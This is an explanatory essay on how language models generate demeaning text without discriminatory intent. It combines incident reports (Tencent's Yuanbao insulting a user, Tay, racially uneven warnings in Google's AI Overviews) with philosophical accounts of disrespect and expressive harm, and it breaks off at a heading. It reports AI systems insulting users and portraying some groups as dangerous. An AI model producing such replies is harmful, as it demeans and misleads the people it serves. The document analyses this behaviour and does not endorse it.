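# Demeaning text from AI systems without discriminatory intent: the harm and how to assess it

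## How language models produce demeaning text that nobody intended

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots, writing assistants and the summaries above search results run on language models. Some of the text they generate demeans people, meaning that it treats or presents them as having lower standing because of their group. It may be a crude insult to a religion or a kind remark that only women receive. In many cases, as far as anyone can tell, nobody involved had a discriminatory intent, which is an aim to disadvantage or insult people because of their group. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how to judge these cases. Some hold that only a disrespectful mind can demean anyone. Others look to the public meaning of the text, its effects, or the company that released the system to the public.

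### Insults with and without a provocation

In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, an AI assistant that the Chinese company Tencent builds into its messaging app WeChat, for help with some code. A bug had stopped an emoji feature from responding to double-clicks, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). Yuanbao generated replies that called the request stupid and included the words "get lost". This happened twice within two hours, and the user posted screenshots and a screen recording. The user said the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language, according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026). Tencent apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". It also said its logs showed that no human had written the replies and that nothing the user did had triggered them. These claims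 rest on Tencent's reading of its own records, and calling the event a rare anomaly doesn't explain what caused it. In February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image and, after several rounds of changes, got an obscenity about his mother in place of the blessing, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

Microsoft had a different problem with Tay, a chatbot it launched on Twitter in 2016. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) reports that users tricked Tay into producing discriminatory statements within 24 hours, and Microsoft soon took it offline. Those users wanted Tay to produce such statements, whereas the Yuanbao user wanted working code. People could blame Tay's users, and perhaps Microsoft for not expecting them.

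Yuanbao's insults were rude but unrelated to the user's group, so they were not demeaning in the sense used here. A case from August 2026 comes closer. People found that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, responded to the phrase "I'm alone with" very differently depending on who was named next. When Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, completed the phrase with "an African", the summary recommended locking the door and calling the emergency services if the user felt unsafe, although the phrase mentioned no threat. By the end of the month, accusations of racism had spread widely in the French media, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

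The most systematic check came from the Italian fact-checking site Facta. *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) reports tests of the Italian phrase, as a woman would write it, with about 45 nationalities. For Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian men, the summary gave the same urgent warning with emergency numbers. For a German or a Norwegian, the advice was to be open. When the testers changed the phrase to describe a man alone with a woman, only the Albanian version still produced a warning.

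The warnings were inconsistent, though. In Facta's tests, "Christian" and "white person" triggered the warning while "Muslim" and "black person" did not, and some users cited this to rebut the charge of racism. A few days earlier, Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, had found the reverse, with a warning for "muslim" and none for "christian" or "hindu". These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed hostility towards one group. They do not make the individual warnings any better, since each still presented somebody as a likely danger because of a single word.

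### How a model acquires associations

Training begins with a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training program shows the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. Formally, the program reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. After many adjustments, the model's predictions reflect which words tend to occur in which contexts. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or fair, or whether its author quoted it to condemn it.

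If the name of a religion often appears near words for violence in the training text, the model will give such words a higher probability when the name comes up. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, mentions a documented "Muslim-violence bias" in models trained largely on text from English-language websites. He stresses that the patterns come from the text and need not match the actual distribution of traits among people. For example, newspapers report a bombing but not the millions of believers who went to work that day, and a model trained on newspapers reproduces that selection. Zajko uses the sociologist Massimo Airoldi's phrase for this process, the "conscienceless reproduction of recurrent data patterns".

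Associations also form indirectly. A model can associate the name Emily with difficulty in mathematics even if no sentence in its training text links the two. "Emily" occurs in the same kinds of sentences as "she" and "her", and those words occur in many discussions of women's confidence in technical subjects. Because the model uses the same parameters for all of these words, patterns it learns from those discussions carry over to "Emily". Deleting every slur from the training text would leave such associations largely intact.

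The replies in the Google case may reflect more than what the model absorbed in training. AI Overviews also draws on web pages at the time of the search, so a warning could come partly from those pages, or from a safety rule triggered by messages that resemble a call for help. Outsiders who see only the replies cannot tell these causes apart.

### What post-training suppresses

After this first stage, a model continues text in whatever direction the text was going, including ugly ones. Developers therefore add post-training, which uses ratings, examples and written rules to shape the model's answers. In a common version, hired workers write example answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Workers then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one, following the developer's instructions. The developer uses these choices to train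 a second model to predict which answers workers would prefer, then uses its scores to adjust the first model.

Human feedback has a large effect on what models say. Zajko observes that the major chatbots now typically affirm human equality when a user asks about a marginalised group, and push back against derogatory language. But he thinks the change is mostly superficial. In his account, models pick up inequalities from training text, human feedback partly neutralises them, users and testers find prompts that bring them out again, and developers patch those in turn. The testing company Giskard found harmful associations in all 23 models it examined, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026).

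Suppression stays partial for two reasons. First, raters see only a sample of the requests that users will eventually make, and an unusual phrase or a long conversation about emoji may be unlike anything they rated. Second, a rater who compares two answers to one request can spot a slur but cannot tell whether the model answers Emily differently from James. Each answer might look excellent on its own, and a rater would notice the difference only by comparing Emily's answer with James's, which the usual rating task does not involve.

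### Why the same prompt yields different replies

At each step, the model scores every possible next token. The system turns these scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random in proportion to them. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce dull, repetitive text. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the top candidates. A token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*).

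Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words can continue a sentence about some group: a neutral word with a score of 2, a mildly favourable one with a score of 1, and an insult with a score of −2. At a temperature of 1, the insult comes up about 1.3% of the time. At 0.5 its share falls to about 0.03%, and at 2 it rises to nearly 8%. The model's associations are the same at all three temperatures. Post-training changes the scores themselves and may greatly lower the insult's score, but the insult can still appear.

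Even rare insults matter at the scale on which companies run these systems. If a request produces an insulting reply once in 10,000 runs, a tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million users make the same request, they will get about a hundred insulting replies. Tencent's description of a "low-probability anomaly" may well have been accurate, but it is not very reassuring for a service with tens of millions of daily users.

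The system also predicts each token from the text that came before, including tokens it drew by chance. A single hostile word therefore makes a hostile sentence more likely, and a hostile reply that stays in the conversation can make another one more likely. This could explain why Tencent's chatbot insulted the same person twice in two hours, although Tencent has not confirmed any such explanation.

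A system's output can vary for reasons other than random sampling. Mitra thinks Google's results almost certainly differed by place, time and user, as search results often do, and suggests sampling as another possible cause. Companies also update their systems without notice. A screenshot of a demeaning reply is therefore good evidence that the system could produce it that day, but not of how often it does.

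### Two invented cases

Real incidents come with missing logs and disputed causes, so two invented examples will serve for comparing the arguments.

A user types the name of a religious group followed by the word "are", and the model completes the sentence with an insult to the group's members.

Two users ask a chatbot for help with an application to an engineering programme. Their requests are identical except for the names. Both get competent, friendly advice, but only the reply to the user with a woman's name adds that the mathematics "can feel intimidating".

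OPEN closely resembles a real case. Hacker and colleagues describe how a German civil rights group prompted Aleph Alpha's model Luminous with "Muslims are…", and the model continued with "the enemies of humanity".

Reported incidents like HIDDEN are harder to find, partly because nobody in it has a reason to complain. The woman sees one encouraging reply and never learns what the other user received. The closest reported incident is in TechCrunch's *No, you can't get your AI to 'admit' to being sexist*. A Black woman changed her profile picture to one of a white man and asked the AI service Perplexity whether it was ignoring her instructions because she was a woman. The reply in her saved logs expressed doubt that she, as a woman, could understand quantum algorithms and related subjects well enough to have originated her work. But her question had already suggested sexism as the explanation,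 and models readily go along with what a user suggests, whereas the remark in HIDDEN appears without any such prompting. Perplexity also could not verify the exchange and saw signs that it had not come from its service.

### Three kinds of harm

OPEN is a clear example of *expressive harm*, which is harm that lies in what an act or text expresses about people, apart from any material loss. The insult may wrong the group's members even if none of them loses a job or a loan.

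AI researchers more often speak of *representational harm*, the harm a system does by how it portrays groups. The two ideas overlap, and OPEN probably belongs under both, but representational harm can build up without a single offensive sentence. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a system that shows mostly white men when people repeatedly ask for examples of people in important jobs. The harm comes from the whole set of pictures, since no single one is objectionable.

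*Allocative harm* concerns who gets jobs, loans and other goods. Zajko cites research in which language models judged speakers of African American English more negatively, including in the occupations the models associated with them. If an employer used such a model to sort applications and rejected people because of its output, those people would suffer an allocative harm even if they never saw any text it generated about them.

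HIDDEN is useful largely because it is hard to classify. As described, both users get equally good advice, so nothing has been misallocated, though that would change if the remark put the woman off applying. The main views differ on whether the sentence expresses anything demeaning, given that its wording is sympathetic and the woman may even like it.

### Who might hold the prejudice

Five groups of people contribute to a model's reply: the people who wrote the training text, the developers who build the model, the raters who judge its answers, the deployers who offer it to the public in a product, and the users. Any of them could be prejudiced, as the users were in Tay's case. A developer might have contempt for a religion and write that contempt into the model's rules, or a rater might quietly mark down answers that flatter women.

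In HIDDEN, however, all five can be blameless in this respect. The writers might be teachers and mentors who wanted more girls to take up engineering, and who sincerely wrote that the mathematics can feel intimidating at first and that this should stop no one. Their articles were about girls, so the reassurance became associated with female names. The developers collected the articles along with everything else. The raters preferred warm answers, as most people would. A university then put the chatbot on its admissions page to help applicants, and an applicant signed her request with her name. The demeaning element, if there is one, is the difference between two replies, and nobody wrote or saw that difference.

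OPEN is less clear-cut. An insult of that kind very likely comes in part from training text by people who meant it, though the training text will also include news reports that quote the insult and essays that attack it. Those who meant it wrote for some other audience, perhaps years earlier, and had no part in building, running or using the system. Its developers may have worked hard to suppress this sort of output, and the user may have been starting a homework essay.

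Freedom from prejudice is also a fairly low standard. Zajko argues that companies suppress racist and sexist output mainly to protect their reputations and their business. A developer with that motive need not look down on anyone, but has much more reason to prevent OPEN, which makes headlines, than HIDDEN, which no user can notice. A developer who never compared replies across names might be careless or indifferent, and whether such indifference counts as disrespect depends on how one understands disrespect.

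## The view that demeaning someone takes a disrespectful mind

On one view, text demeans people only if somebody behind it holds them in low regard or is thoughtless about them. Text with no such mind behind it can still be false, ugly or harmful. This view builds on the fact that people often excuse an insult once they learn that the speaker didn't mean it. They laugh or offer a correction when a visitor garbles a greeting into an obscenity, but take offence when a neighbour uses the same word on purpose.

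### Two accounts of disrespect

This view draws mostly on philosophers who ask why discrimination is wrong. Larry Alexander, in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* (1992), located the wrong in a false judgement. On his account, treating a person according to a mistaken belief that they have lesser moral worth is wrong "regardless of the gravity of its effects". A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry shows the appeal of this idea. An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. He convincingly blames her performance, nobody ever learns his motive, she soon finds a better-paid job, and the firing doesn't affect the position of women in general. He still seems to have wronged her, and since the usual harms are absent, his attitude is the obvious explanation.

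Disrespect may not require a false belief about moral worth, though. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher of discrimination, imagines two scientists who perform painful experiments on animals, and assumes for the sake of argument that animals and humans have equal moral status. One scientist believes that animals count for less, while the other knows that they count equally and hurts them anyway. Only the first acts on a false belief, yet the second seems no better and perhaps worse.

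Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) covers both scientists. He holds that respecting people as equals means giving their interests equal weight in deciding what to do, unless there is good reason to discount them. Both scientists fail to do this, whatever they believe. A person can therefore be disrespectful by failing to give others' interests this weight, without hostility or contemptuous beliefs. Eidelson adds that "it is not enough to reason in good faith". He thinks respect also has a second part, which concerns people's autonomy.

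Frej Klem Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, makes this account more exact before rejecting it. Let *w* be the weight that someone's interests deserve and *g* the weight that a decision-maker gives them. The decision-maker shows disrespect when the ratio *g*/*w* is lower for one group than for another. Suppose that every job applicant's interests deserve a weight of 10. An employer who gives 5 to one group and 10 to everybody else has ratios of 0.5 and 1. A second employer gives that same group its full 10 but gives 20 to a group she reveres, so her ratios are 1 and 2. She undervalues nobody, but by this definition she disrespects the first group as much as the first employer does, because its ratio is again half the other group's. A firefighter who saves a baby before a parrot disrespects neither, assuming that a parrot's interests deserve less weight, because each gets the weight it deserves.

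Alexander and Eidelson both accept that harm, as well as disrespect, can make discrimination wrong, and Eidelson thinks many forms of discrimination are wrong only because of their effects. His account can also allow that discrimination is sometimes wrong because of what it expresses. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applied a slightly modified version of Eidelson's account to decision-making software and concluded that discrimination by such software is wrong because it does harm, expresses a demeaning social meaning and reinforces stigma. The claim that text *cannot* demean without a disrespectful mind therefore goes further than either philosopher did and needs a further argument.

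One argument for this view imagines an ignorant tourist who repeats a foreign slur without knowing what it conveys. If nobody suffers and the tourist could not have known better, it is hard to say what was wrong with uttering it. If somebody does suffer, the harm explains the wrong, and if the tourist should have checked the word's meaning, the carelessness explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for accounts based on public meaning, such as Deborah Hellman's, and credits the objection to Eidelson. The argument is good as far as blame goes, but it does not quite show that the slur demeaned nobody. A bystander from the targeted group could forgive the tourist completely and still think that the word put people like her down.

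### Does disrespect make an act worse?

Thomsen's main objection is that we can learn something about a person from their disrespect, but not whether their act is bad. In one of his examples, Adam is deciding whom to invite to a study group that would benefit everyone in it. He gives the benefit to Fatima less weight than the same benefit to Christopher because she is Arab, and he leaves her out. In a second version, he discounts her interests by the same amount but also enjoys the company of Arab people, which exactly offsets the discount, so he invites both. Adam is equally disrespectful in both versions, but in the second he does the right thing for poor reasons, and Thomsen finds nothing bad in the invitation itself.

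Defenders of the disrespect account have a case that is harder for Thomsen to explain. Adam Slavny and Tom Parr describe Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being around dark-skinned students. She secretly arranges extra places for them at Oxford, which they prefer, and nobody loses a place as a result. Slavny and Parr think that she still acts wrongly and that her motive explains why. Thomsen replies that she also breaks the rules of her job and shows a bad character, and either could explain why her conduct seems wrong. He then changes the story so that Helen has no prejudice and interferes only to win a drunken bet. Her conduct still seems about as bad to him.

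These are judgements about invented cases, and not everyone will share them. If Fatima learned how Adam had reached his decision, she might well feel demeaned despite the invitation. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak argue that when people act on contempt for a marginalised group, the contempt they show is part of what gives the group its low standing, so in such cases motives do matter to whether an act is wrong. Alexander himself, in *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016), found none of the existing explanations persuasive, including his own earlier ones.

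Someone could accept Thomsen's argument and still hold that demeaning others requires disrespect. But that claim would then matter much less. If disrespect is evidence only about the agent, knowing that no disrespectful agent wrote a text helps very little in judging how bad the text is.

### The argument that a model cannot insult anyone

A parallel argument starts from language. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the words a person utters from the illocutionary act, which is what the person does in saying them, such as promising, warning or insulting. Paul Grice, also a philosopher, tied such acts to layers of intention. A woman who tells her brother that it is raining intends him to believe it, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. An insult would presumably need similar layers, with the speaker intending to humiliate the hearer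 rather than to make them believe something.

Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" is the best-known source for the claim that language models have no meaning to convey. They described a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers cannot help interpreting the result as they would any other language. But if only one side of an exchange has any meaning to convey, they argued, the meaning readers seem to find in the other side is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) quotes this passage.

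*Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* (Aytekin, 2025), a two-part essay on a Belgrade law blog, applies this view to insults. Aytekin argues that an insult needs an intention to offend, an understanding of what the words mean and a conscious subject who feels something like anger or contempt. In his view, training a model to predict text gives it no wish to hurt anybody, and the model neither grasps the history that makes a slur painful nor feels contempt. He therefore calls its output a "simulacrum", which has the outward form of an insult without the act of insulting. The emotion condition seems the least secure, since people can insult each other without feeling anger or contempt. The other two are more plausible, and either would be enough for the argument if models lack it.

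Even if models can state facts, as some people think, they might still be unable to insult anyone. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues similarly that a chatbot that could make assertions would still lack the attitudes that a genuine apology requires. An insult is more like an apology than a statement of fact in this respect, because it expresses the speaker's own low opinion of someone.

Ordinary usage is looser than this view allows. A man may insult a colleague who grew up in Leeds by complimenting her English, even if he only means to be kind. A defender of the view can answer that he still assumed something about her, and that the insult lies in that assumption. This answer leaves open whether a model assumes anything.

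In the second part of his essay, Aytekin argues that offence at such text is still justified. We should not be offended by the AI, he writes, but "we are right to be offended by what its output represents". He reasons that slurs do damage whatever their origin, that they reproduce prejudice from the training data, and that people design, release and sometimes misuse these systems. He borrows the phrase "mind-less morality" from Luciano Floridi, who argues that artificial systems can matter morally without having mental states.

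This position is sensible, but it weakens the view that demeaning someone takes a disrespectful mind. If the damage a slur does or the history it carries can justify offence, then offence can be justified even when no mind is behind the slur. Only the appeal to human responsibility fits easily with the view, and it works only where some person was disrespectful or careless.

### Whether a chatbot counts as a speaker

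Stone and Stojnić think that Bender and colleagues require too much for words to have meaning. They imagine a doctor who wants to remind a child about a school test but sends the text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse read the message correctly, even though the doctor did not mean to ask for a medical test. Similarly, someone who intends to say "racket" but says "bat" by a slip of the tongue has still produced the word "bat". Words have public meanings because of conventions and the history of their use, and Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's words have them too. If so, the sentence about a religious group in OPEN has an insulting meaning, and readers who see an insult in it are not mistaken.

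They deliberately leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by its words. Their argument therefore has limited force against the mind-based view, whose holders can accept that the sentence is insulting but deny that anyone has insulted anybody. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) similarly avoids ascribing intentions to the system, but does so by basing the meaning of such output on how human readers interpret it.

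Others go further and treat chatbots as speakers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT makes assertions and has beliefs and desires much as people do. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give reasons on both sides. Developers train chatbots partly to be informative, and the systems can defend a claim, explain it or withdraw it when a user shows that it is wrong. But chatbots may lack understanding, belief and intention, and they handle other people's states of mind unreliably. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that a real speaker has something to lose, whereas losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot. They compare a chatbot that users can correct to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints.

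Williams and Bayne take a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is not quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is doing something close to it. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, though in a different way. By extension, the output in OPEN might be a proto-insult. That is more than a simulacrum of an insult, but people do not hold toddlers fully responsible for the rude words they repeat. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cautions that even if assertion requires belief by definition, so that a model is capable only of "quasi-assertion", it does not follow that quasi-assertion is an inhuman form of communication. Similarly, calling the output in OPEN a quasi-insult does not establish how much it differs from an insult.

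One can also identify a speaker without attributing a mind to the model. Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, compare AI systems to traffic lights, which do not speak but which a transport authority uses to give orders. They argue that AI "girlfriend" apps likewise rank women below men, because the apps offer users a partner who can never refuse them and whose personality they can adjust with a slider. The designers chose these features, even if they never intended the message. The argument works well for features that somebody chose, but poorly for OPEN, where the developers may have tried to prevent the insult, and for HIDDEN, where nobody chose to give only the woman the remark about mathematics.

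### Could the model itself be prejudiced?

Even if everyone who contributed to a reply is free of prejudice, the model itself might be prejudiced. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many leading accounts of belief and desire allow "language agents" to have both. Language agents are programs that combine a language model with written records of plans, goals and observations. On one such account, believing something is roughly being disposed to act and reason as if it were true. A model disposed to treat women as though mathematics frightened them might then count as believing that mathematics frightens women. Philosophers who tie belief to the internal workings of human minds can reject this conclusion, and a bare model that completes a sentence, as in OPEN, lacks a language agent's written goals and plans.

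Williams and Bayne discuss experiments that they take to reveal states somewhat like beliefs and intentions inside language models. In two of Meta's LLaMA models, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Another team found internal states that represent tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, and could start or interrupt a task by altering them. A state that worked like prejudice would have to represent a group's members as lesser and affect the model's answers about them across many subjects. Neither team looked for such a state. Other tests find hidden associations in models, but these alone do not amount to attitudes.

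Psychologists describe implicit biases that influence what people do without their awareness, even when people sincerely reject those biases. Eidelson suggests that such biases can still act as a person's reasons. Anyone who agrees, and therefore counts unconsciously biased people as disrespectful, cannot rule out disrespect in a model merely because it has no awareness of its associations.

But there are other grounds for excusing it. Eidelson treats disrespect as a failure to give people's interests the weight they are owed. Only something that can weigh interests can fail in this way, so a thermostat disrespects no one. It is unclear whether current models can weigh interests. The inconsistency of Google's warnings is also evidence against a settled attitude.

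Even if the model in HIDDEN believes that women find mathematics intimidating, that is a belief about how women feel, not the judgement of lesser worth that Alexander's account requires. Nor need it lead the model to give women's interests less weight. The suggestion that models may be prejudiced is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the model's innocence in OPEN than in HIDDEN.

### OPEN, HIDDEN and human carelessness

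If models lack the relevant kind of mind, OPEN is much like the tourist's slur. The sentence is insulting, but neither the model nor the user has demeaned anyone. Anyone who wrote such a sentence in earnest in the training text did demean the group, but that was a separate act.

HIDDEN has no culprit of this sort, even a distant one. It could still be discrimination in a purely descriptive sense. On one definition, discrimination means putting someone at a disadvantage that their group membership explains, and a standard test is to change the group and see whether the result changes. Swapping the names in HIDDEN changes both the group and the result, although it is debatable whether one sympathetic sentence is a disadvantage. Definitions based on a decision-maker's reasons would exclude the case, because nobody had the applicant's sex in mind. Either way, the reply itself is not disrespectful.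 Sahlgren similarly concedes that, on his account, secret discrimination by decision-making software may be morally neutral in some narrow circumstances. He calls this conclusion striking, and HIDDEN shows why, as the difference in treatment there is innocent partly because the woman cannot find out about it.

The view is more helpful for judging the people who built and released the system than for judging the reply. Thomsen ranks the ways someone can come to discount others' interests, and his ranking applies fairly easily to developers. A team that had good reason to think names made no difference was merely unlucky. A team that reached the same belief through sloppy reasoning deserves some blame, and more if it reasoned sloppily because it disliked the people affected. A team that never considered the question is negligent, and Thomsen would blame it about as much as the sloppy one. The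 worst team knows its system belittles some users, accepts that they matter as much as anyone, and releases it anyway.

Alexander's account applies only to developers who think less of the people affected. Eidelson's also applies to some negligent developers, because respecting people includes trying to find out what their interests are. But on the comparative version of his account, carelessness is disrespectful only if it is uneven. A company that tests for insults to Christians but never for insults to Muslims gives Muslims' interests less weight. If it tested for neither, it might be reckless towards everyone without showing any group less respect than another.

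Any wrong these companies do occurs before the system produces a word, so it would exist even if, by luck, no insult ever appeared. The same sentence can also appear with or without such a wrong behind it. Two universities' chatbots might send an applicant the same remark about intimidating mathematics, though one team spent months comparing replies across names and the other never thought of it. On this view, only the second team could have wronged her, and she could not tell from the reply which team had built the chatbot.

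## The view that public meaning can demean without intent

Suppose two universities' chatbots send an applicant the same remark about intimidating mathematics. If her complaint is about what the remark conveys, it should apply equally to both universities, however careful their teams were. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a view of this kind in *It's Not the Thought That Counts* (2005). She argues that people who focus on intentions confuse whether an act is wrong with how much its author is to blame. By intention she means what someone aims at, and she thinks people often classify others by group without aiming to. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because even a director who wants only the best player may let a stereotype affect what he hears.

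### Expression and power

Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, gives two conditions for demeaning someone. The act must express that the person is less worthy of concern or respect than others, and whoever does it must have the power to put that person down. In one of her examples, the apartheid authorities on Robben Island, where Nelson Mandela was imprisoned, made black prisoners wear short trousers and let prisoners of other races wear long ones. Boys wore shorts, so the rule presented black men as children. Shorts may well have been more practical in that climate, so it is hard to explain the wrong by any material disadvantage.

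She uses the example against Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar who argued that racial segregation was wrong because it humiliated people. By his definition, a person is humiliated only if they go along with the insult. Mandela wore the shorts without accepting the status that went with them, so the rule did not humiliate him, but it still wronged him. Rosa Parks may not have felt demeaned when she refused to move to the back of a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, but Hellman thinks the city still demeaned her.

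An act's meaning depends on the society around it. A school that seats teenagers at the back of its bus and small children at the front shows no contempt for teenagers, who like sitting at the back and are not excluded from much else in society. Hellman regards such meanings as objective. Anyone judging a practice has to interpret it and cannot simply ask people what they take it to mean, although how to interpret it well is a hard question.

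Power, in the sense this condition requires, doesn't depend on the effect an act happens to have. The difference between an order and a request is similar. A boss who tells an employee to do something has given an order even if the employee ignores it, while an employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request, even if the boss complies. Hellman judges who has power by what one party can do to the other, such as fire, jail or mock them. She uses the condition to explain why the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covered hotels but exempted people who let rooms in their own homes. A hotel and a homeowner who turn away a black traveller express much the same thing, but the homeowner usually lacks the power to do more than insult him.

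Hellman can therefore answer the case of the tourist who innocently repeats a foreign slur. Under her conditions, his lack of power over anyone there, rather than his innocence, explains why he insults people without demeaning them.

### What the act has to express

In Hellman's view, an act demeans people only if it expresses that they count for less. Telling people they are bad at something does not express this, because one can think poorly of someone's abilities and still think their interests matter as much as one's own. A teacher who tells an off-key child to mouth the words at a concert may be a cruel or bad teacher, but he has not expressed that the child counts for less. Racial segregation did express this about black children, which is why she thinks it demeaned them.

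By 2014 she worried that this standard was too demanding. Supporters of laws that reserved marriage for opposite-sex couples said the laws expressed a view about marriage, and even a critic might hesitate to read them as saying that gay people have less worth. Another scholar raised the example of traditional gender roles with her, since someone can think men and women are suited to different tasks without thinking that women matter less. And some acts send no clear message, as when an employer rejects a disabled applicant because adapting the workplace would be expensive.

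She therefore added that an act can also express disrespect by failing to take someone's interests adequately into account. A child who leaves dirty dishes all over the kitchen for a parent to find after work is mildly disrespectful in this way, but such everyday thoughtlessness does not demean anyone. When a decision affects whether someone can work or marry, however, the same kind of failure may amount to not seeing the person as an equal.

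Hellman presents this as a sketch, and it brings her somewhat closer to Eidelson, whose account of disrespect also depends on the weight people give to others' interests. She tries to keep the test objective by asking how important the interest is in a particular society, whatever the decision-maker thought of it. This determines how serious a failure is, but the test still requires someone who failed to consider the interest.

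### Attitudes that nobody holds

In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes address the puzzle of how a text could express contempt when nobody feels any. They define expression as the way an act or statement manifests a state of mind, and distinguish it from two things people easily mistake for it.

Something can express a state of mind without being caused by it. Musicians can play sad music without being sad, and the sadness is in the music. Lawmakers who feel no contempt for black people could still pass a law that expresses it, such as one that denies black people the vote, to please white constituents. A state of mind can also cause something that does not express it. Excitement sends some people with narcolepsy to sleep, but their sleep doesn't express excitement.

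Communication, unlike expression, requires an intention that others recognise one's state of mind. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to get away with a purse, although she does not want anyone to know about it.

Anderson and Pildes say that the attitude an act expresses, which its author need not hold, comes from how the act fits with a community's other practices and its history. Men in American offices once routinely complimented female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. They argue that the habit was insulting even then, because men did not treat one another that way at work and because it matched a long tradition of keeping women out of responsible positions. The community must be able to recognise a public meaning if its members reflect hard enough, but they need not have recognised it yet.

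The term *expressive harm* had entered this debate a few years earlier. In *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights*, Pildes and Niemi (1993) wanted to explain why the US Supreme Court had objected to a strangely shaped voting district in North Carolina even though nobody's vote had lost weight. They defined an expressive harm as one that "results from the ideas or attitudes expressed through a governmental action" rather than from the action's material consequences. In their view, such harms are mostly social because they damage shared understandings more than they burden particular people.

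That definition covers only governments. Anderson and Pildes extended the idea to private conduct. In their account, a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express an inappropriate attitude towards her. For example, neighbours who casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn show disregard for you, which is a harm beyond the litter you would also have if a storm had blown the same bottles over from their bin.

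Applied to text from a chatbot, the example of sad music suggests that a sentence can express contempt that nobody feels, so the insult in OPEN can be contemptuous although no one intended it. But an expressive harm also requires someone whose treatment of others rests on some principle, as the example of the beer bottles suggests. One could therefore agree that the sentence expresses contempt and still ask whether anybody has treated the group with contempt.

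### Whose act is a chatbot's reply?

The philosopher Karoline Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* (2024), thinks Hellman's account suits algorithms particularly well, although Hellman did not have them in mind. People often don't know that an algorithm has treated them differently, so a test that depended on their feeling demeaned would miss many cases. The account also does not require intent. Reinhardt mentions "emergent discrimination", in which harmless-looking data combine during machine learning, or in a new setting, to produce a demeaning pattern that not even the developers wanted.

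Reinhardt adds a reason why demeaning people is wrong, taken from Immanuel Kant. Everyone owes others respect. This duty concerns conduct, so people can fulfil it, whatever they feel, just by refraining from acts that deny others their dignity. This fits a system without feelings, but someone must still bear the duty. Reinhardt leaves open who that is and whether the duty can pass to technology.

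The model itself is a doubtful source of a demeaning message, for the same reasons that people doubt it can insult anyone. The organisation that offers the chatbot to the public is a more plausible source. Hellman's definition covers policies and practices as well as single actions, and a university that puts a chatbot on its admissions page has adopted a practice of answering applicants with whatever the system generates. Hellman treats the bus driver's order to Parks as the city's message, and a chatbot's reply might be the university's message in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because officials in Montgomery could read the rule that the driver enforced, whereas no university rule contains the chatbot's remark about mathematics.

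Anderson and Pildes's account of how groups express attitudes only partly helps here. They imagine a residents' association whose members all dislike one neighbour but have agreed not to let such feelings guide the association, which still invites him to parties. The association is friendly to him although none of its members is. By the same reasoning, a company could express an attitude that none of its staff hold. But the account requires the members to be jointly committed to expressing the attitude, and the developers in OPEN were committed, if anything, to the opposite. Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, sees the same difficulty in the beer-bottle case, since careless neighbours have not jointly committed to being careless.

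A variation on that case seems closer to what companies do. Suppose your neighbours know that their bin blows over in every storm, but keep leaving it, full of bottles, beside your fence. They never throw anything, but by the third storm, their failure to move the bin shows that they don't care about your lawn. A company that releases a system knowing that it sometimes generates insults about a religion is in a similar position. A company whose system had passed careful tests is more like a neighbour whose bin blew over in a freak gale. This is a reasonable way to find an agent behind the text, but it makes the answer depend on what the company knew, and the appeal to public meaning was meant to avoid such questions.

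### Power over users and over everyone else
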